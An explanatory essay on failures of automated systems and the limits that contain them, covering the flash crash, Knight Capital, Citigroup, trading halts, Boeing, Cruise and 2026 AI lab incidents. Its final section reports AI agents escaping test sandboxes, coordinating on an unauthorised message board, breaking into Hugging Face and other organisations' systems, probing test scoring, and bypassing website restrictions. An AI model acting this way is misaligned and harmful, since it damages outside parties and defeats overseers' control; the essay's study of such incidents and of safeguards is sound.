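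Testing programs together would help, but nobody can test every combination. Ten programs with three possible versions each can be combined in 59,049 ways. Testers have to choose the most worrying cases, such as all ten programs receiving the same false signal or the largest buyer suddenly dropping out.

### Lessons from aviation

Baxter and Cartlidge argue that high-frequency trading could learn from aviation, an early example of people supervising fast, complicated machines. Airlines compete for take-off and landing slots, as trading firms compete for brief opportunities. Pilots and traders also face the problem Bainbridge described of having to take over from automation when they are out of practice.

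A person needs about 150 to 200 milliseconds to respond to a simple sound or light, while a trade can take as little as 10 microseconds. A program could therefore make 15,000 to 20,000 trades, one after another, before the trader supervising it could react to the first. Air traffic controllers take regular breaks to stay attentive, but even a well-rested trader could not follow individual trades at that speed and can watch only delayed summaries.

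Aviation also controls how aircraft affect one another. Aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart and queue for a limited number of runways. The controllers who direct them do not work for the airlines, so they have no reason to favour one airline over another. In a market, by contrast, a firm that notices a rival's faulty program may profit from it, which can deepen the rival's losses before anyone has found the fault.

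Baxter and Cartlidge discuss a proposal from Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, to make traders leave orders in place for a minimum time. Nanex suggested 50 milliseconds for price quotes. A minimum time might have slowed the rapid resale on 6 May. But a firm that cannot withdraw an order while prices are falling may protect itself by offering worse prices or leaving the market sooner, so there would be fewer buyers when they are most needed. Keeping aircraft apart does not have this drawback because aircraft, unlike buyers and sellers, do not need to meet.

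Aircraft collision avoidance may be a better model. When two airliners are on course to collide, equipment on each plane warns the pilots and coordinates the instructions, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The trading firms' safeguards were not coordinated, and many responded the same way at the same time, roughly as if both planes had climbed.

Aviation investigators can also work from flight recorders. The SEC had no comparable records in 2010, and the regulators' staffs took almost five months to publish their findings. Baxter and Cartlidge accept that blindly copying some habits from aviation could do harm. They cite the Swissair Flight 111 accident, in which following a checklist made a bad situation worse.

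They would leave different decisions to different levels. A computer could shut down one faulty trading program, while closing an exchange should involve some coordination between people. That division is sensible for decisions that can wait, but the five-second pause on 6 May worked partly because people did not have to confer first. Regulators later added automatic pauses for individual shares.

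### Experiments with trading programs

Judging how often such failures happen requires data on more than one crash. Baxter and Cartlidge describe work by Neil Johnson and colleagues, who examined share prices from 2006 to 2011 and found many sudden swings lasting less than a second. The swings became more frequent while the S&P 500 was falling fastest. They may have helped to destabilise the market, or an unstable market may have produced more of them, and the study cannot establish which.

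Cartlidge and Dave Cliff tested the effect of speed in a small artificial market where people traded with programs. When the programs could react within 100 milliseconds, people and programs traded with each other less than one would expect in a fully mixed market. The separation was smaller when the experimenters slowed the programs closer to human speed. This supports the idea that very fast programs can form a market of their own, which people can watch but hardly take part in.

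In the first round of the experiment, a programming error made the programs trade at prices far from the sensible level, and nobody noticed until the researchers analysed the data afterwards. If the people running a simple laboratory market could miss a fault like that, supervisors of a real market could too.

These programs followed fairly simple rules. An AI agent built on a language model can read the news, weigh arguments and change its plan, so it may not follow the crowd in the same way. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve gave language models a classic herding experiment, in which each trader has some private information about what an asset is worth and can see how the market has moved. The models relied mainly on their private information and followed the crowd less than human participants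 had. But the researchers could make them herd by guiding them to maximise profit when herding was the profitable choice.

That result is mildly reassuring about one kind of herding, in which traders ignore what they know and copy others. It is less reassuring about the flash crash, where programs acted alike without needing to copy one another, because they had similar rules and saw the same signals. A thousand copies of one model could all sell after reading the same misleading headline, even if each reasoned independently.

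The Bank of England raised this possibility in 2025, in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system*. It warned that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which Lewis Hammond and colleagues published the same year, treats unstable feedback between agents as one of several ways AI systems could fail together. Neither work reports a crash that such agents have caused.

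### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

The conditions behind the flash crash could arise among AI agents that do other kinds of work, such as buying inventory, booking freight or answering customers. Some of these conditions would be weaker than in 2010. Agents built on language models often take seconds per action, so a supervisor has more time to react to any one agent. But a thousand agents that each act every ten seconds take 6,000 actions a minute, far too many for a person to follow.

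Similarity among AI agents could be a bigger problem than similarity among trading programs was in 2010. Trading firms mostly wrote their own programs, but enough firms had chosen to stop trading when prices jumped that some shares ran out of buyers. If many companies build agents on the same few models, the agents may behave alike in ways that no one chose. Different instructions and data would make them less alike, but nobody can tell by how much without testing them together.

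The largest difference is in what people can do once a failure begins. Every E-Mini trade passes through one exchange, which can stop them all at once. Shares are harder to halt because they trade in several places, and traders can move to another exchange when one pauses. The ten wholesalers' purchasing programs are harder still, because they place orders on separate systems with several suppliers, and no single organisation can pause them all or even see what they are doing. A company that provides the underlying model could cut off every agent that uses it, but that could cause another simultaneous withdrawal, with thousands of businesses losing their agents at the same moment.

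Markets also have prices, so an automatic pause can be tied to an unambiguous signal, such as a fall of six index points. A group of agents that are sending emails, changing software and negotiating contracts has no obvious equivalent, so it would be hard to say when a pause should begin.

The damage would usually be harder to undo as well. The exchanges could cancel more than 20,000 trades that evening because they had a record of each one and authority over the people who had made it. A supplier may take back some screws, but a customer who has read a confidential email will still know what it said. An agent may also have deleted files that nobody had copied.

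The ten wholesalers can still reduce the risk in their own small market. The factory could tell them how many boxes it is making, so their programs would not have to infer a shortage from one another's orders. Each wholesaler could also give its program an absolute limit, such as 1,100 boxes a week, as well as a limit relative to its last order. The ten programs could then order no more than 11,000 boxes in total, so the factory could always deliver at least 91% of their orders once its machine was working. The fund company's program had a relative limit, 9% of volume, but no minimum price and no maximum number of contracts per minute. Either would have slowed or stopped the sale as the market emptied, though part of the company's hedge might then not have been in place that day.

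## Knight Capital and the limits that act without waiting for a person

The flash crash involved many programs reacting to one another, but a single faulty program can also do great damage before anyone stops it. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, lost more than $460 million because it installed software incorrectly. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order that settled the case, explains what happened. Knight accepted it without admitting or denying its findings.

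### One server out of eight

Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would send orders without stopping if it was switched on again.

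In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. The staged release probably revealed no problems because the first servers had no such orders to process until the exchange's program started on 1 August.

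When the market opened at 9:30 that day, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept trading regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled but did not pass this on to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies and would have to buy them back.

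### The missed chances to step in

Knight's staff had an hour and a half to find the fault before it lost the firm any money. Starting at 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them.

Soon after the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop trading. The firm's main risk screen did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It gave no automatic alerts, and its figures became late and inaccurate when trading was heavy. Because the account held trades from several sources, staff could not quickly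 tell where the position had come from.

Knight's technology team then looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible first response to a fault, but this code had kept Power Peg switched off, so Power Peg began running on those servers too. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight would have lost some business that morning by disconnecting the router, but staff could have done so without first understanding the fault.

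### How delay became loss

Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute the router ran:

| Time before the router stops | Loss at the average rate |
|---|---|
| 1 second | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million |

These figures are rough because the losses did not build up evenly. Stopping early would probably have cost less than the table suggests, since a firm can usually sell a small unwanted holding without moving the price much. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades during those 45 minutes and the price moved by over 10%.

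Even an excellent supervisor might need five minutes to notice the problem, rule out a display error and find someone able to stop the router, whereas an automatic limit would not have needed that time. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $148 million a minute, to $6.65 billion. At that rate, the router would have reached the account's $2 million limit in less than a second. That limit may have been too low to enforce, because ordinary trades also passed through the account. But the router would have reached even a $200 million limit, a hundred times higher, in about 80 seconds. If trading had stopped there, Knight would have lost about $14 million, assuming the same loss per dollar of shares.

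Knight could have done better still by comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a control the SEC found missing. If a customer orders 500 shares and the router has bought 500, any further purchase is a mistake. This check works equally well for orders of any size, and nobody has to guess how large a loss is tolerable.

Knight had received a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. One of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for strategies that exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, far less than the later trading loss.

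### Limits on firms and markets

By the time of Knight's loss, American brokers already had a legal duty to limit such mistakes. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, and Knight's was the first case the SEC brought under it. Exchanges and European regulators have since added other safeguards:

| Limit | What it measures | What it does |
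|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | The price and size of orders, apparent duplicates, and the firm's total exposure | Rejects the order |
| Price band | How far a share's price is from its recent average | Blocks trades outside the band, then pauses trading if the price stays at the edge |
| Market-wide halt | How far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close | Stops trading in all shares |
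| Kill switch | Nothing, unless the firm connects it to another limit | Cancels the firm's waiting orders |

Rule 15c3-5 requires pre-trade checks on orders that people type as well as those that programs send. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), each firm chooses its own thresholds but must be able to justify them. A firm that uses separate controls for several exchanges must coordinate them, because five limits of $10 million would otherwise allow $50 million in total. The rule does not cover ordinary futures, so it would not have applied to the large futures sale in the 2010 flash crash.

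Where a check is placed matters as much as its threshold. Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but the router itself created the excess orders. Knight also capped how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening, which included all 212 orders.

Two months before Knight's loss, the SEC approved price bands and revised market-wide halts, which it describes in *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. The exchanges began using the bands in April 2013. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, explain how the bands worked in 2015. For most large companies' shares, the band was 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, and twice as wide just after the opening and just before the close. If a share had averaged $100, nobody could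 sell it for less than $95 in the middle of the day. If sellers were still offering it at $95 after 15 seconds, trading paused on every exchange for at least five minutes and reopened with an auction.

Because the band moves with the average, it can miss a steady fall. A share that loses 4% every five minutes may never reach the edge of its band, yet it will lose nearly 40% in an hour. Price bands also protect the market better than they protect the firm at fault, which can lose a great deal by buying millions of shares it does not want at normal prices.

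American shares stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The earlier rules required a 10% fall in the Dow, so its 9% drop in the flash crash did not trigger a halt. The lower thresholds still would not stop a fault like Knight's, because an index of 500 companies can stay steady while the prices of a few dozen shares are badly distorted.

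In the European Union, a firm that trades by algorithm must have a kill switch that can cancel all its unfilled orders on every exchange at once. The switch cannot reverse completed trades, so if Knight had pressed one after 20 minutes, it would still have had billions of dollars of shares to sell or buy back. Someone also has to decide to press it, unless the firm connects it to an automatic limit.

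EU rules also require firms to test algorithms away from live trading and to set limits on an algorithm's trading before its first live use. Testing the new code would not by itself have prevented Knight's losses, because that code worked on the seven servers that had it. The firm needed to check which code was running on all eight.

### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

Ten years later, Citigroup's London-based trading firm had many of the limits that Knight had lacked, but it lacked a crucial one. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gives a minute-by-minute account. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for their dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, which made the sale worth $444 billion.

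The trader checked the total in a box that normally showed the value of the sale. But a data feed had failed, so the software used a price of −1 for each unit and displayed −58,000,000. The size of the number matched what the trader expected. Other boxes on the screen showed the true total, but the trader did not check them.

At 8:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which regulates the firm's financial soundness, 65 were hard blocks that a trader could not override. The rest were soft warnings, which the trader dismissed all at once without scrolling through the list. One soft warning should have shown the size of the whole sale, but because of the missing data, it showed only that the total could not be found. A final window did show a total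 of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The sale passed through the firm's controls as follows:

| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on single orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
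| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

By the time the trader cancelled the sale at 9:10, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares had fallen just over 4% from the previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The hard blocks applied to each order separately. One of them stopped any order above $2 billion, so the 349 orders could have totaled almost $700 billion without triggering it. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the whole sale since 2013. That limit was $4 billion in 2022 and would have stopped the entire London sale. The London desk adopted the same figure after the mistake, but it is 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so a smaller mistake of the same kind could still get through.

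Most of the suspensions came from a rate limit, which suspended 226 orders because the trading system was sending messages about them too fast. Another control suspended trading in any share whose price had moved more than a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since, so the control stopped only eight orders. The firm could have avoided this by giving the looser threshold an expiry date.

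The trading program also happened to limit the damage. It was designed to spread each order over the day, so it sold only a small part of the shares in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled. If it had tried to sell everything at once, the other controls might have stopped more orders, but the loss could still have been far larger.

The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. When the market fell sharply during the firm's own sales, that desk checked newswires to find out why. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team's email about the problem arrived 20 minutes after the sale had ended. The trader found the mistake by chance while checking a colleague's work at 9:07, then needed several attempts to cancel the sale.

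The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems separately without following an order through all of them. The regulator had repeatedly told the firm since 2018 that its trading controls were poor. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million.

### Do halts calm markets?

Pre-trade checks stop a mistaken order before it reaches the market. Trading halts are harder to judge because they also stop sound trades and may change how people behave. A five-second pause seems to have helped the futures market recover from the 2010 crash, but one success is weak evidence that halts work.

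Critics worry about a "magnet effect", in which people who fear a halt rush to sell and so trigger it. Suppose an investor has to raise cash by the evening, and the index is down 6.5%. She had planned to sell gradually, but a halt at 7% could leave her unable to sell, so she sells everything now. If enough investors do the same, the index's loss reaches 7% and trading halts. Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023) describes an economic model in which prices become much more volatile as they approach the threshold. In that model, a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall.

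In January 2016, a new rule in China stopped stock trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On the first day, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. and 7% at 1:33, about six minutes after trading resumed. The authorities dropped the rule within a week. The rule seems to have encouraged selling, because the two thresholds were so close that anyone who still wanted to sell had good reason to hurry. But bad economic news might have pushed prices down just as far without it.

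Larger studies disagree about how common the effect is. *Can Price Limits Help When the Price is Falling?* found that prices on the Shanghai exchange moved faster and trading intensified as prices approached a daily limit. But Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 brief interruptions on two European exchanges and found that trading gradually slowed beforehand. Jamaica Observer's *The World Federation of Exchanges finds circuit breakers effective* reports that traders held back just before the four market-wide halts in the United States in March 2020, and that prices steadied afterwards. The federation represents exchanges, which have an interest in defending halts, but its result agrees with Clapham's.

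Researchers disagree partly because they define the magnet effect differently. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Dong, Chen and colleagues studied nine halts in six countries in March 2020 and found that prices moved faster before the limit, while trading volume usually fell. The Shanghai study also found below-normal volume as prices neared the lower limit. Buyers may have withdrawn, perhaps because they would be unable to resell during a halt. A simple rush to sell would not explain the falling volume.

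Faster price falls before a halt are also weak evidence on their own that traders sell because they expect the halt. Halts happen only after large falls, so a researcher who looks back from each one will usually find prices dropping quickly, even if nobody was thinking about the halt. A better test would compare these falls with equally large ones on exchanges without a nearby halt threshold.

The clearest case of trading halts going badly in the United States is 24 August 2015. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that SPY, the S&P 500 fund, was down more than 5% before the opening. E-Mini futures had fallen to their limit of 5% below the previous close. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that safeguards on the New York Stock Exchange then delayed the opening of nearly half the shares held by exchange-traded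 funds (ETFs), funds that themselves trade like shares. Traders trying to value an ETF therefore had neither a freely moving futures price nor up-to-date prices for many of the shares it held.

ETF prices plunged, and the price bands repeatedly triggered pauses. There were 1,278 halts that day, and Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate that ETFs accounted for more than 1,000 of them. Gerig and Murphy count 302 ETFs that paused, so each paused more than three times on average.

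The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that limits on the price at which paused funds could reopen slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund worth $95 pauses at $60, and each auction can reopen it at most 10% higher. It needs five auctions, and at least 25 minutes of pauses, to get back to $95.

Late openings were not the only cause. InvestmentNews noted that a large fund of Nasdaq shares, which did not depend on the New York exchange, also swung sharply. Gerig and Murphy found that the quarter of ETFs that followed the S&P 500 most closely were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that followed it least. Investors who wanted to get out of American shares quickly would naturally sell the funds that followed the index closely. Pauses were also more common among ETFs whose trading volume had risen most, and whose waiting orders had fallen most, compared with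 the previous four Mondays.

In more ordinary conditions, the results are better but still mixed. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, found that prices tended to move back within the old band after a pause. This suggests that many pauses followed a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers, though prices might have recovered without a pause. Compared with exchanges' simpler pause rules before 2013, price bands led to fewer pauses in the shares of large companies and more in those of smaller companies. The bands did not reduce the number of trades that exchanges later cancelled, which Moise and Flaherty used as a rough measure of mistaken trades.

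Short halts probably do more good than harm when they cover closely related investments together and let prices return quickly to a sensible level. The evidence that short halts cause a widespread rush to sell is weak, at least in Europe and the United States. But the evidence also does not show that halts reliably bring buyers back. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reports that differences in how exchanges responded worsened the problems in August 2015, and that the exchanges later agreed to coordinate their responses.

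### Spending caps, rate limits and reversible actions

Other automated systems can use the same kinds of limit. Suppose a fault makes the wholesaler's purchasing program place the same $499 order ten times a second. Every order is below the $500 limit per order, but the program spends about $300,000 a minute. If the company also allows at most 60 orders an hour, the program can spend no more than $30,000 an hour. Its normal 300 orders in an eight-hour day average about 38 an hour, which is well within that limit.

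The buyer can also undo the damage if she acts soon enough. Suppose suppliers let her cancel any order within an hour. With the rate limit in place, the result depends on when she finds out and whether the company also has a daily spending cap:

| When the buyer finds out | Spent by then | She can cancel | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one hour | $30,000 | $30,000 | Nothing |
| After three hours, with no daily cap | $90,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
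| After three hours, with a $50,000 cap | $50,000 | Nothing | $50,000 |
| As soon as the program reaches the $50,000 cap | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |

A cap that silently stops the program achieves little more than the rate limit here, because by the time the buyer notices, the orders are too old to cancel. The company should make the cap alert her at once, or have her check at least hourly.

The wholesaler could add a comparison like the one Knight lacked. Before each order goes out, separate software could add its quantity to the warehouse stock and the orders already on their way, then block the order if the total exceeded six weeks' sales. That would catch repeated orders long before the program reached its spending cap. Similarly, a company that lets an AI agent pay refunds could block any refund without a matching purchase, or any second refund for the same item.

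A company that runs many agents needs a shared cap on their total spending as well as a limit for each agent. Twenty agents with daily caps of $5,000 each can together spend $100,000 a day, much as Citigroup's 349 orders could each pass a limit designed for one.

A blocked action can do harm too. A hospital's ordering program might reach its cap just as the hospital needs extra blood for an emergency, so someone must be able to approve the order quickly. That override should require a second person or make the approver type the amount, because people soon learn to click through a warning they see every day. If an agent is moving customer records when it reaches a rate limit, it should finish or undo the current transfer before it stops, or some records may end up in neither place.

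These limits, like the caps in a staged rollout, do not bound the harm a single permitted action can cause. An agent that may send only one email an hour can still send a customer's medical history to a stranger. The company can make some actions reversible, for example by keeping backups the agent cannot reach, but it must block the rest or require approval for them.

Limits on money and speed also miss harm that builds up at an ordinary pace. A hiring program could wrongly reject one qualified applicant in 50 for years without triggering either limit. The company would have to check a sample of rejected applications to find out.

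## Withdrawing and restoring authority after a failure

An automatic limit can stop a faulty system within seconds, but people then have to decide whether to let it run again. If the purchasing program places a disastrous order, the wholesaler needs to know what went wrong, why its checks missed it, and what would show the program is fit to resume. An aircraft maker, a robotaxi company and two AI developers have had to answer the same questions with far more at stake.

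### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, a flight-control function that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. At first MCAS could move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to slower flight and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation, and MCAS could activate repeatedly.

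The safety case for MCAS relied on pilots to correct a false activation within about four seconds. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to do this in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, so it depended on the company to pass on such findings. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA group responsible for training requirements about the expansion of MCAS. US airlines' manuals and training materials did not explain MCAS.

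On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly activated MCAS, an automated system that pushes the nose down, on Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. On 10 March 2019, MCAS forced down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, and many other countries followed. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, 135 days after the first crash.

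By then the MAX had made roughly half a million flights. Earlier 737s had about 0.2 fatal crashes per million flights. An equally safe aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one crash in half a million flights, but only a 0.5% chance of two or more. One crash could therefore have been bad luck. But the FAA already knew after Lion Air that one bad sensor could send the aircraft into a dive, which was a better reason to ground it than the crash rate.

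The FAA let the MAX fly again on 18 November 2020. Under the new design, MCAS compares readings from both sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. Airlines had to install the software, train their pilots in simulators and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service. Other regulators made their own decisions, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

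Boeing's own authority took longer to return. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting the company issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. The conditions set in 2020 had dealt with MCAS, and meeting them could not show whether Boeing's factories were assembling aircraft properly. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue certificates again for some aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks.

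### Cruise

In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Cruise's cars had driven several million miles without a driver, and the company claimed they had fewer collisions than human drivers. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

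On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and steered towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Engineers hired to investigate concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on.

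The next day, Cruise staff showed officials a video of the collision without mentioning the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then. In some meetings a poor internet connection may have prevented officials from seeing the whole video, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

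On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise could still test its cars with a driver. It updated the software on all 950 of its cars in November, but it also had to satisfy the DMV to regain the permits, and the DMV set no deadline. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay $500,000.

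Cruise restarted at an earlier stage, first with people driving the cars manually in Phoenix and then with automated cars that had safety drivers. It never offered driverless rides again. In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. GM might have made the same decision without the collision, but Cruise had spent more than a year without a driverless service while Waymo expanded.

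### AI agents that left their test environments

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests its models in "sandboxes", isolated computers meant to limit what the models can affect. In July 2026 it was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products. It had tested the sandbox beforehand, and it expected the agents to work offline and mostly alone.

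According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

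In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed that agents were messaging each other and gaining forbidden internet access, but the people who handled the next incident did not know how significant this was. In early July, heavy agent activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed exposed credentials, restored the agents' access and resumed the tests, with no evidence that the agents' behaviour had changed. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

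Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An OpenAI security alert led staff to the agents three days later, and on 21 July the company announced its involvement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that it stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards models for success) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

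As a condition of resuming, OpenAI required automated monitoring whenever its more capable models used tools in this kind of training or in evaluations. If the monitoring detects a likely serious breach, staff have 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the work, a rule Knight Capital's staff did not have in 2012.

In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape the new environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that they succeeded in some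 cases, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. An outside company had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted that the earliest of the three cases had gone undetected for about three months and questioned whether Anthropic would ever have found them unprompted.

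Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out some tests with internet access. In August, while gathering records for METR, staff found a fourth incident, from January, that the search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

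According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August the tests and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk training environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring. Outside testers must now confirm before each test that the environment is sealed and the task is solvable, tell the model what is off limits, and stop it if it breaches those limits.

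Anthropic withdrew more access in October. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude had submitted real online forms and worked around websites' restrictions, so the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company does not appear to have restored that access.

### What should earn authority back

The four organisations differed greatly in how long they took to act and in what they got back:

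| | First incident | Authority withdrawn | Authority restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | October 2018 | March 2019 | November 2020 in the United States |
| Cruise | 2 October 2023 | 24 October 2023 | Only for cars with a safety driver |
| OpenAI | May 2026 | July 2026, then again in September | Training resumed on 1 October, without internet access |
| Anthropic | January 2026, found in August | Summer 2026 | Most training and testing by 31 August |

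Cruise lost its authority the fastest, partly because its staff had left out part of the crash when they reported it to the DMV. A regulator that learns a company hid part of a crash has reason to doubt every report the company has filed, including those that supported its permits, whereas a software fault alone gives it reason to doubt only one manoeuvre. Cruise fixed the software in about a month, but the fix could not restore the DMV's confidence in its reports.

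Concealment does not always harm a company this much. Boeing misled its regulator before crashes that killed 346 people, yet it kept its business and the MAX returned to service. Airlines had ordered thousands of the aircraft and had only one other large manufacturer to turn to, while San Francisco could easily manage without Cruise. Regulators may therefore need to be strictest with the companies that are hardest to replace, because the market will punish them less.

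OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents soon after they understood them. But OpenAI had overlooked warning signs for weeks, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) faults it for failing to act on several of them. Failing to notice a problem damages trust less than hiding it, though outsiders may struggle to tell which has happened.

A system's earlier record is also a poor reason to restore its authority, since that record was good enough to win approval before the failure. Restoring authority requires evidence about whatever failed. Boeing's new software for MCAS met this requirement because it removed the reliance on one sensor. OpenAI's early July repairs did not, because agents still trying to get around the test soon found another way.

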